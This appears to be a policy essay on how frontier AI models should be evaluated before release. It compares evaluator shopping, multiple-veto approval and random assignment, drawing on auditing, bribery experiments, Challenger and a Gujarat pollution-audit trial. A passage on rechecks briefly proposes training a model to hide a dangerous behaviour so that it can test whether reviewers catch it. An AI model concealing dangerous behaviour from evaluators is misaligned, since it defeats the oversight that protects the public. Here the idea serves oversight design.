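*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses evolutionary game theory to test the incentives in such a market. The theory describes how strategies spread when people copy those that have worked best. In the model, developers can behave safely or recklessly, and private regulators can invest in good monitoring or settle for poor monitoring.

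Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each reckless developer they catch can fail, because developers learn to match their behaviour to the regulator's effort. They recommend "vigilant incentives", which reward regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a thorough review costs a verifier $1 million more than a careless one, and developers cut corners only when the verifier is careless. A $5 million bounty for finding problems would go unclaimed, because thorough verifiers would have no problems to find and careless ones would miss those that exist. Careless verifiers would still be $1 million better off, so thorough reviews would eventually disappear.

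The government could pay every verifier $5 million unless it discovers that the verifier missed something. If it discovers 40% of the failures, a careless verifier can expect 60% of the payment, or $3 million, while a thorough one keeps $4 million after spending $1 million on extra work. Being thorough earns more whenever the government discovers more than 20% of the failures, which is the $1 million extra cost divided by the $5 million payment.

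The FRONTIER Act's licence works similarly. An IVO keeps it unless it has missed something important, so the reward is the value of its future fees. But those fees would presumably come from developers, who can choose a less demanding verifier. If being thorough also costs the verifier $3 million in lost business, the total cost rises to $4 million, and thoroughness would be profitable only if the government discovered more than 80% of the failures.

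That is a lot to ask for dangers that may never cause visible harm. The bill does let the government look for failures before an accident. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, and the wording seems to let a different licensed IVO do it. How well the licence worked would depend heavily on how often the Under Secretary used this power.

The bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. This may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but a careless IVO would risk little more than its licence and reputation.

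### Objections to the market

Critics mostly accept that AI needs outside reviewers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls from policymakers, advocates and industry for independent assessment. The disagreement is about whether a reviewer can be independent when the company it reviews selects it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, described the problem at a California Senate hearing. CalMatters quotes Saurous as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that they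 are invited back.

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit rules bar fees that depend on the result, but such rules don't remove this pressure, because the developer can still hire someone else next year.

Anthropic, which would be subject to these rules, favours pooled or government funding for evaluators, as the critics do. In June 2026 it also proposed that the law require each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator. At the same time, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. None of the American laws or bills compared here makes release depend on passing such a test.

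Revoking licences is also hard when there are few verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so the largest developers might all have to use the same organisation. If it did poor work, revoking its licence would leave them with nobody to hire, much as stricter rules left Europe short of notified bodies for medical devices. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed. Licensing more IVOs would make it easier to revoke a bad one's licence, but would also give developers more to choose from.

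## What goes wrong when every body must approve?

A developer that needed every reviewer's approval couldn't avoid the strict ones, but it would have to wait for the slowest to finish. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months and Transluce's six weeks. If OpenAI needed approval from both before a release, it would wait four months with both working at the same time, or about five and a half with one working after the other.

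Reviews can overrun, and the slowest of three usually takes longer than a typical one. Suppose reviews take six weeks on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few take much longer. Three reviews in sequence then take 18 weeks on average. Three at once take 11 weeks on average, although the first answer arrives after an average of two.

Changes to the model add more delay. If Cedar demands a change after Ash and Birch have approved the model, their approvals apply to an outdated version, and they may have to review the new one. Suppose each body demands a change to 30% of the versions it sees. All three accept a given version only 34% of the time, so the developer needs 2.9 rounds of review on average, or 32 weeks with simultaneous reviews. With one body it would need 1.4 rounds and about nine weeks. These figures probably exaggerate the gap,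 since reviewers who already know the model should be quicker the second time.

Although delaying a dangerous model is useful, delaying a safe one deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. This adds to the loss from safe systems that are never approved. If a model would have helped doctors find ten more early cancers a week, an extra 23 weeks of review means doctors find 230 cancers later than they could have. Those patients won't know that a review affected them, so approvers will probably hear less about them than about the victims of a false approval. Delay can also make people less safe if it keeps an older model with known flaws in use.

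### A concession for each approver

An approver with a veto can also ask for something in return for not using it. The economists Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled the result with a car park where drivers need a green permit from one owner and a red permit from another, and each owner sets a price separately. The car park is an anticommons, a resource that goes underused because several people can each keep others out. The better-known tragedy of the commons is the opposite problem, in which a pasture is overgrazed because nobody can exclude anyone.

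In the model, each dollar added to the total price turns away the same number of cars. Suppose 120 cars would come if parking were free, and each dollar turns away ten. A single owner does best to charge $6, which brings in 60 cars and $360. Two owners could match that by charging $3 each. But if one raises her price to $4, her income rises from $180 to $200, while the other's falls from $180 to $150. The other owner has the same incentive. They end up charging $4 each, with 40 cars and a combined income of $320, so both they and the drivers are worse off than at $3 each.

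With n owners, the number of cars is 120/(n + 1). Three owners would get 30 cars between them, and nine would get 12.

An AI approver would more likely ask for changes than for money, such as another test or a restriction on a feature. Each demand might be reasonable, but together they could make a release not worthwhile, and no approver has to consider what the others have asked for. Buchanan came across a similar case in Sardinia in 1999, where an investor who wanted to build a seaside and hunting resort needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board and a wildlife protection agency.

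Buchanan and Yoon's model fits some approvers badly. They acknowledge that officials may not try to collect as much as they can, and that the law may let officials refuse only for good reason. They also accept that environmental authorities have prevented some harmful projects. In the car park example every missing car is a loss, whereas some AI models shouldn't be released. But an official who objects on principle can be harder to satisfy than one who wants money, because no compensation will change their mind.

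### OpenAI and two attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed, in practice, the attorneys general of both Delaware and California not to object. It had started as a nonprofit under Delaware law, with its headquarters and much of its property in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop the plan.

OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California prompted it to. Under the new plan, the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024 and announced on 28 October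 2025 that she wouldn't object. Fortune (2025) described this as clearing a critical regulatory hurdle. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is dated 27 October 2025.

The main safety terms are the same in both states. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

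Each attorney general also took steps the other apparently didn't. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to analyse the deal and secured advance notice of significant governance changes. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained closer supervision. The nonprofit must give his office 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, and must pay for any experts he hires to review them. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission. OpenAI also agreed to continue reducing risks to teenagers.

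The second review therefore added something, since regular meetings and notice of changes should make it easier to spot an attempt to weaken the nonprofit's control. But we can't tell whether the main terms needed two reviews, because the offices worked together and either might have obtained them alone. Under one of California's terms, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties. This looks more like a concession made to win approval than a safeguard. It helps California's economy and does little for safety, although it may also help the attorney general monitor the company.

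Coordination probably saved time, but it also made the two offices more likely to share a mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, both attorneys general relied on the same weak safeguard. Their reviews concerned the company's structure, so they are limited evidence of how two bodies would handle the release of a dangerous model.

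### When reviewers rely on each other

A reviewer who knows that others will check may work less carefully. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous systems and a careless one misses half. If their errors are independent, three careless reviewers together let through 0.5³, or 12.5%. One careful reviewer would keep the public safer, without the expense of paying three.

This can happen even if the reviewers care about the public. Suppose a careful review costs $100,000 more than a careless one, 5% of systems are dangerous, and each false approval does $10 million of harm. If there is only one reviewer, taking care prevents an average of

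0.05 × 0.4 × $10 million = $200,000

of harm, where 0.4 is the difference between the two miss rates. The extra work is clearly worthwhile. If two careless colleagues must also approve, they stop three-quarters of the dangerous systems that the reviewer lets through, so the same care prevents only $50,000 of harm. Careful colleagues would reduce the benefit even further. All three reviewers therefore have a reason to be careless.

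Reviewers would have to become much less careful to cancel out the benefit of having three of them. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous systems, three whose mistakes are independent do worse only if each misses more than 46%. If each missed 20%, the three together would let through 0.8%.

Reviewers are also less tempted to rely on each other when the stakes are higher. If a false approval does $1 billion of harm, it is worthwhile for a reviewer to take care even when both colleagues are careful. But this assumes that reviewers take all of the harm into account, and a private evaluator may think more about its own costs and reputation.

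### What joint audits show

Financial auditing offers some evidence on whether a second required signature improves a review. In a joint audit, two independent firms divide the work, check each other's part and sign a single report. France has required joint audits for many companies since 1966. Denmark required them for listed and state-owned companies from 1930 until 2005, when it dropped the rule because of the cost and a belief that one auditor could take a more complete view.

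Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland reviewed the research on joint audits for the Dutch finance ministry in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (2021) and found that most studies detected no effect on audit quality. One study followed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that joint audits made no significant difference to abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments and that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign of manipulation. A comparison of France with Italy and Britain also found no difference.

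The second firm seems to raise audit fees. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that fees were higher in Denmark under the old rule, and that they were higher in France than in comparable countries. The French figures are harder to interpret because French auditors also have fixed six-year terms, which might affect their fees.

Sweden is an exception to the findings on quality. Companies there that chose joint audits had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings than those with one auditor. But companies that choose a second auditor may already be more careful.

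A second full review could still be useful even though most studies found no effect, because joint auditors divide the work instead of each examining everything. Some companies with two signatures probably had little more than one audit. In Denmark, one firm often billed more than 80% of the fees. A French report in 1993 found that both auditors belonged to the same network at a fifth of the 100 largest companies, and the profession then banned this arrangement. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* also describes attempts by large audit networks to get round the rules in both countries during the 1980s.

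In an experiment that Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe, Hoos and colleagues asked senior Dutch auditors and partners from one of the largest firms to judge whether a company was likely to survive. Some expected an internal review by their own firm, some were in a joint audit and some expected no review. Those expecting an internal review were the most sceptical, and those in the joint audit were the least. Hoos and colleagues suggest that joint auditors may feel less accountable because they share the consequences of a mistake. The experiment covered only one kind of judgement, but it is better evidence of slackening than the national comparisons, which can't separate auditors' effort from how they divided the work.

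Joint audits can also leave room for opinion shopping, even though both auditors must sign. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which the two auditors compete to please the client. The client can't overrule either auditor, but it usually chooses both and could hint that it will replace the less agreeable one. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014) predicts that pairing a large firm with a small one can make the audit evidence less precise, because one firm relies on the other's work. Both predictions come from theory, and the size of either effect in practice is uncertain.

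### Bribing two officials

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. If two officials each go along with a quarter of corrupt deals and decide independently, both should go along with only one in sixteen.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 people who played a bribery game for real money. In each of ten rounds, a briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who kept the bribe could then do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4, but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity. In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

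Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, the success rate was 47% if each received the full bribe and 42% if they split it. The officials clearly weren't deciding independently. Schikora concluded from their choices and messages that discussion tended to favour the more profitable option, and that pairs were better at seeing that keeping their side of the bargain would bring more bribes later.

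That last point is unusually important in this game because an official could take the bribe and do nothing in return. A corrupt deal therefore depended on trust, and the briber could trust pairs more. Two AI approvers in separate institutes might never have a chance to discuss a bribe.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* cites one by Frank and colleagues in which the principle also increased corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, instead required two people on the briber's side to agree. This reduced bribes when the game was repeated, but had no effect in a single round. The evidence doesn't show that a second approver generally encourages bribery, but we also can't assume that multiplying two officials' rates of corruption together gives the right rate for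 the pair.

### The Challenger launch

NASA's history seems at first to support requiring more approvals. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Heimann applied his theory of agency failure to NASA before and after the accident. He argued that NASA had weakened its successive launch checks since the Apollo programme, which made it more likely to launch when it shouldn't.

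The presidential commission that investigated the accident supports part of this account. It found that staff cuts had seriously limited NASA's safety work, and that some safety offices answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

The *Challenger* launch needed approval at four levels, starting with contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and every level approved it. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' objection. Another senior approver with the same information would probably have approved the launch too.

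In a summary of her research for people who fight wildfires, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) attributes the disaster partly to NASA's existing organisation and to early warnings that it ignored or misinterpreted. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, so engineers and managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. An extra approver who accepted that reasoning wouldn't have stopped the launch.

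NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the accident, but it lost *Columbia* in 2003 after growing used to another defect, foam that broke off the fuel tank. Heimann's theory about how the structure of reviews affects mistakes may still be right, but *Challenger* is weak evidence for it, because one loss in 25 shuttle flights isn't enough to separate the effect of the structure from the effects of pressure, missing information and bad judgement.

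### Who answers for a failure?

After a false approval, every approver can point out that the others approved too. NASA's senior officials could say nobody had told them about the engineers' advice, and Thiokol could say NASA had pressed it to reconsider.

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that when the European Commission consulted on joint audits, many investors and business groups similarly feared that the lines of responsibility between the two auditors would be unclear. One remedy is to make both auditors liable for the whole report, so that neither can escape a claim by blaming the other. But a careful auditor may then have to pay for a careless one's mistake. Dijkgraaf and colleagues note that auditors may charge clients extra for this risk.

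Sharing the penalty avoids that unfairness but makes slackening worse. In the earlier example, a reviewer with two careless colleagues could prevent $50,000 of harm by being careful. If the three split the cost of any false approval equally, that reviewer would save only about $17,000 by doing so.

It can also be hard to say who is responsible for blocking a good system. If a developer gives up after three approvers each demand expensive changes, each can say that its own changes alone were affordable.

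### When a further approval still reduces risk

Whether another required approval makes the public safer depends on how much the new reviewer catches and how much the existing ones slacken. Let M be the share of dangerous systems that get past the existing reviewers now, and M′ the share that would get past them once they knew that somebody else would check. If the new reviewer would also approve a share m of those systems, the extra requirement reduces false approvals only if

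m × M′ < M.

If adding a second reviewer raises the first one's miss rate from 10% to 20%, the second has to catch more than half of what the first misses for the two together to miss less than the first did alone.

A second reviewer who runs the same tests on the same data will probably miss the same problems as the first. One who uses a different method is more likely to catch them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes how NASA began experimenting after the accident with risk assessments that were independent of its normal engineering analyses. The programme's manager argued that these assessments could detect common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts at once. In AI oversight, one body could test how a model responds to requests for dangerous help, while another checks its training records for signs of the same danger.

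The new reviewer also needs its own access to the facts. If it sees only a summary written by the developer or another reviewer, it can't notice what the summary leaves out. The officials who approved the *Challenger* launch had this problem. The reviewer should be able to examine the model and talk to staff who disagree with the decision to release it. Reviewers could also record their verdicts before learning what the others decided, and compare evidence afterwards.

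Finally, each reviewer should be accountable for every dangerous system it approves, even if another reviewer stops the release. Suppose an authority charged a reviewer $10 million for each such approval. However careful the other reviewers were, taking care would then save the reviewer $200,000 on average, more than the $100,000 cost of the extra work.

Requiring every body's approval can help the authority find dangers that reviewers miss before anyone gets hurt. If Cedar refuses a system that Ash and Birch approved, and further tests confirm the danger, the authority knows that Ash and Birch both missed it. The authority would have to penalise false refusals as well as misses, or a reviewer could keep a perfect record by refusing everything.

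## How can an approval system prevent shopping without giving every body a veto?

A developer can shop for an evaluator only while it controls who reviews its model, which results become public, or which evaluators get paid. Lawmakers can take away that control without letting every evaluator block a release. They can make developers disclose earlier attempts, have someone else choose and pay the evaluators, or require some approvals but not all.

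### Disclosing earlier attempts

A disclosure rule lets the developer choose its evaluator but makes the developer reveal reviews that went badly. American listed companies have long had such a rule for auditors. A company that changes auditors must disclose the change in a public filing within four business days. The filing must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, whether the auditor's recent reports included an unfavourable opinion, and whether the two had disagreed about the accounts. The company must also ask the old auditor to write to the Securities and Exchange Commission confirming or disputing these statements, and must publish the letter.

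The letter is probably the most useful part, because it means the company's account isn't the only one. Even so, Lennox found shopping under such rules in the 1990s. A company has nothing to disclose if it starts with a lenient auditor, stays with one or wins concessions by threatening to leave.

The AI Act requires a provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. This stops the provider from running several applications at once and keeping the best result, but under the European Commission's *Annex 7* the provider still applies to "a notified body of their choice".

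The United States considered requiring medical researchers to disclose earlier ethics reviews of their studies, but decided against it. Before researchers test a new drug or device on people, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the study. In 1998, the health department's inspector general said it had "heard of a few situations" in which researchers or their sponsors disliked one board's review and switched to another without telling the new board about the first. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the Food and Drug Administration asked the public whether researchers should have to tell each board about earlier reviews.

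The agency's questions raise several problems that such a rule would have to settle. A board can refuse a study, approve it with conditions or ask for another round of review, and any of these might count as unfavourable. Requiring researchers to disclose only unfavourable reviews would rest on the assumption that those reviews are right more often than favourable ones. If researchers had to disclose every review, boards might have to start writing down their reasons for approving studies. A board might also copy the decision of a more famous one instead of judging the study itself. The FDA would also struggle to punish anyone for hiding a review if it didn't know the review existed.

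The FDA received 55 comments and dropped the idea, giving its reasons in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and didn't think it was a serious problem. Many worried about delay and extra work, especially for studies at several sites. The FDA concluded that shopping either didn't happen or didn't matter enough to justify a rule.

The comments were weak evidence, though, because a board that hadn't been told about an earlier refusal wouldn't have known that someone was shopping. Two years later, the GAO, which investigates for Congress, began an undercover test in which it sent three boards a study of an invented medical device with bogus specifications. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that only one, Coast IRB, approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate how common bad reviews were,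 and the test doesn't show that real researchers shopped. But a sponsor could have got that study approved by trying all three boards without mentioning the refusals.

The objection about workload is weaker for frontier AI, which has only a few developers and evaluators. A public register could record each review when it starts, with the model's name and the questions under review. Each entry would have to end with a result, a withdrawal or a reason for stopping. Both the developer and the evaluator would have to file, so neither could hide a review alone. A new evaluator could write its verdict before reading the earlier ones, to avoid copying them.

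Such a register would stop developers from trying several evaluators and showing only one result. It would also reveal when a developer dismissed an evaluator in the middle of a review. It wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator on the first attempt.

### An experiment with assigned auditors

A stronger remedy is to stop the company under review from choosing its reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this for two years at industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

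Since 1996, a court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to undergo an audit every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and water leaving the plant, and reported to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board recertified auditors every two years, could decertify them for false reports, and didn't let an audit firm work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

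The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool
- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks
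- in the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers' (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest).

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how truthful its auditors were. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

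The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. These firms were responding to different incentives, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the smoke readings under the new system were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

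Plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

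The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the board used its powers. When it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings slightly above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected the board to act on them. An honest report on an AI model would also need an authority willing to act on it.

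Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but there was no comparison group without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could shop for lenient ones. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. A law that adopted only pooled payment for AI evaluators would therefore rely on a measure that the experiment never tested alone.

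Assignment also works only on companies that submit to a review. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit, although the official penalty was closure. Some had good reasons, such as a change of products, but the filing records suggest that very dirty plants under the old system avoided audits.

Gujarat extended the approach to the whole state in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, describes the new scheme as having random assignment, set fees and rechecks, but doesn't mention the accuracy bonus. India's national audit rules now provide for random assignment too. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the success of those rules will depend partly on auditors' capacity and independence.

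The recheck is the hardest part to copy for AI. Smoke has a true concentration that an engineer can measure again ten days later, but two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model's help with a pathogen is serious. An overseer could avoid this problem by creating cases with known answers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which a supervisor changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. In AI, a government institute could train a model to hide a dangerous behaviour and send it through an ordinary review. The invented hip implant and the GAO's invented device were tests of this kind, and each exposed a careless approver without hurting anyone.

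### Who would assign and pay AI evaluators?

Anthropic (2026) proposed several similar measures in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. To prevent what it called "evaluator shopping", it suggested that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

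The framework also deals with restricted access, which random assignment doesn't solve. One of its enforcement options would let an agency stop a developer from deploying more models if the evaluator had a conflict of interest, lacked the right skills or didn't get enough time and access. The agency could keep the restriction in place until the developer fixed the problem. A developer would therefore gain little from inviting a strict evaluator and hiding the worst evidence.

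However, the framework only suggests random assignment. The duty it recommends, to engage at least one qualified evaluator, would presumably let a developer choose which one. The suggested rating would also reward a well-argued lenient report as much as a well-argued strict one. Rating evaluators partly on how many planted dangers they found would fix that.

The pooled funding that Anthropic favours would weaken a developer's threat to leave, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee from a pool loses nothing by criticising a developer unless the people who run the pool stop hiring the evaluator. If developers run the pool together, the evaluator needn't fear any one of them, but may still hesitate to recommend an expensive new test for the whole industry. Government funding avoids that problem but makes the evaluator depend on politicians and budgets.

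Brundage and colleagues would keep a market of private auditors but standardize the terms of engagement to prevent shopping. Each developer now negotiates its own contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of a review. If every contract had to offer the same access and the same right to publish, a developer couldn't get a milder report by hiring whoever accepted the tightest restrictions. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

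They would set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee this market. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing a selection of their audits. These inspections resemble Gujarat's rechecks, except that inspectors rely largely on the auditor's own files instead of repeating the measurements.

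An overseer is most useful against auditors who lower their standards to keep clients, but it does less to stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor who follows the rules. In finance, stricter supervision of American auditors seems to have reduced shopping only temporarily.

A developer may cooperate less with an evaluator it didn't choose. Jefferson Public Radio reports a related warning from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology that when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, organisations tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A law that assigned evaluators would therefore also need to specify what they can see and whom they can interview. Even then, the public might lose the candour that some developers would show an evaluator they trusted.

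### Reactors, missiles and the right to halt

The law must set how many evaluators have to agree, no matter who assigns them. Nuclear engineers and the military face similar choices and use different rules for different dangers.

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures each quantity, such as cooling water pressure, through several separate channels. With 2-of-3 logic, the reactor shuts down when any two of three channels show a dangerous reading. The other two channels can still stop the reactor if one sensor sticks at a normal reading, and a false alarm from one sensor doesn't shut it down. Many reactors have four channels and shut down on any two, so engineers can take one out for repair and still have 2-of-3 logic.

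This rule suits reactors because a missed shutdown can damage the core, while a needless one cuts off electricity and puts stress on the plant. Engineers still favour safety when the equipment itself fails. In many designs, the control rods drop and stop the reactor if the shutdown system loses power. An AI law could similarly count a missing verdict as a refusal, as long as evaluators had a deadline.

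The US military uses a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may work alone on a weapon, and both people present must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Missile crews operate launch switches too far apart for one person to reach at once. This is conjunctive approval, and it makes sense because nobody can undo a launch. However, the crew checks only that an order is genuine, without judging whether it is wise, and the president can give the order alone. Two people could likewise sign off on the release of an AI model by confirming that everyone followed the procedure, without anyone reconsidering the decision.

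The rule for stopping can also differ from the rule for starting again. One operator can shut down a reactor by hand, but staff normally have to find out why it shut down before restarting it. For AI, any one of three evaluators might be able to pause a model, while two would have to agree before it could resume.

If each of the three evaluators makes errors 10% of the time, as in the earlier examples, 27.1% of safe models would be paused by at least one of them. If all three repeated their first verdicts in the vote on resuming, 2.8% of safe models would stay blocked, the same as under an ordinary 2-of-3 rule. The vote would also eventually let 2.8% of dangerous models run, but nearly all dangerous models would be switched off during the inquiry. If the inquiry produced new, independent evidence, 0.8% of safe models would stay blocked. The pause needs a time limit, because otherwise an evaluator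 could veto a model by delaying the inquiry.

The right to halt a model is more useful when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose a false approval of a downloadable model would be 600 times as harmful as a false refusal. That ratio is above the threshold of 171 calculated earlier, so the model should need all three approvals. If the developer kept the same model on its own servers, and a quick halt would prevent nine-tenths of the harm from a false approval, the ratio would fall to 60 and two approvals would be enough.

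This works only if someone would notice the harm in time. A model could give a would-be attacker the design of a pathogen in an afternoon, and switching it off the next day wouldn't take the design back. For such dangers, the law should treat even the release of a hosted model as irreversible. But one approval is probably enough for an update that repairs a known flaw in a model already in use, because delaying it may do more harm than approving it by mistake, and the developer can go back to the old version.

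### Two evaluators drawn by lot

One design can combine these remedies. An agency keeps a list of qualified evaluators and draws two by lot for each new model. The two review it separately, each for a fixed fee from a pooled fund. If they agree, their answer is final; if not, the agency draws a third evaluator, who decides.

With independent 10% error rates, both evaluators approve a dangerous model 1% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and the third wrongly approves in a tenth of those cases. The false-approval rate is therefore

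0.1² + (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) × 0.1 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The false-refusal rate is also 2.8%. The results are the same as if all three evaluators always voted, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But the third evaluator reviews only 18% of the models, so a decision needs 2.18 reviews on average instead of three. If the developer could instead try all three and needed just one pass, 27.1% of dangerous models would get through, although only 0.1% of safe models would be refused, compared with 2.8% under the new design.

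The design also works when evaluators differ in strictness. If Ash, Birch and Cedar wrongly approve 2%, 8% and 20% of dangerous models, it approves 2.1% of them. A developer that could try all three until one said yes would get 28% of them approved.

The developer can't pick a lenient evaluator or threaten to replace a strict one. It could still resubmit a refused model until it got a favourable draw. With five independent draws, 13% of dangerous models would pass. Later versions should therefore go back to the same evaluators, and the register should record withdrawals as well as refusals. A developer would need a way to object to an evaluator with close ties to a competitor, but if it could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, it would reject the strictest.

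The agency should publish how the evaluators voted. When 5% of models are dangerous, the odds that a model is safe are 1,539 to 1 after two approvals without a refusal, but 171 to 1 after a split decision. Customers and insurers might want to treat the two kinds of approved model differently.

If the third evaluator knows that the others disagreed, it knows its verdict will decide the matter, and the developer can concentrate on persuading it. The agency could hide the disagreement by also sending a tenth of the agreed cases to a third evaluator. That would raise the average to 2.26 reviews, and the extra reviews would serve as rechecks.

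### When evaluators share a blind spot

The figure of 2.8% assumes independent errors. With a shared blind spot like the one in the earlier example, and each evaluator still approving 10% of dangerous models overall, the shares of dangerous models approved would be:

| Dangerous models with a hazard that nobody detects | Two drawn by lot, third decides | Developer may try all three and needs one pass | All three must approve |
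|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 24.1% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The new design keeps most of its advantage over shopping while the bodies' shared blind spot is small. As the blind spot grows, requiring every approval loses its advantage over the new design much faster. With a 5% blind spot, a third veto would reduce false approvals by less than one percentage point.

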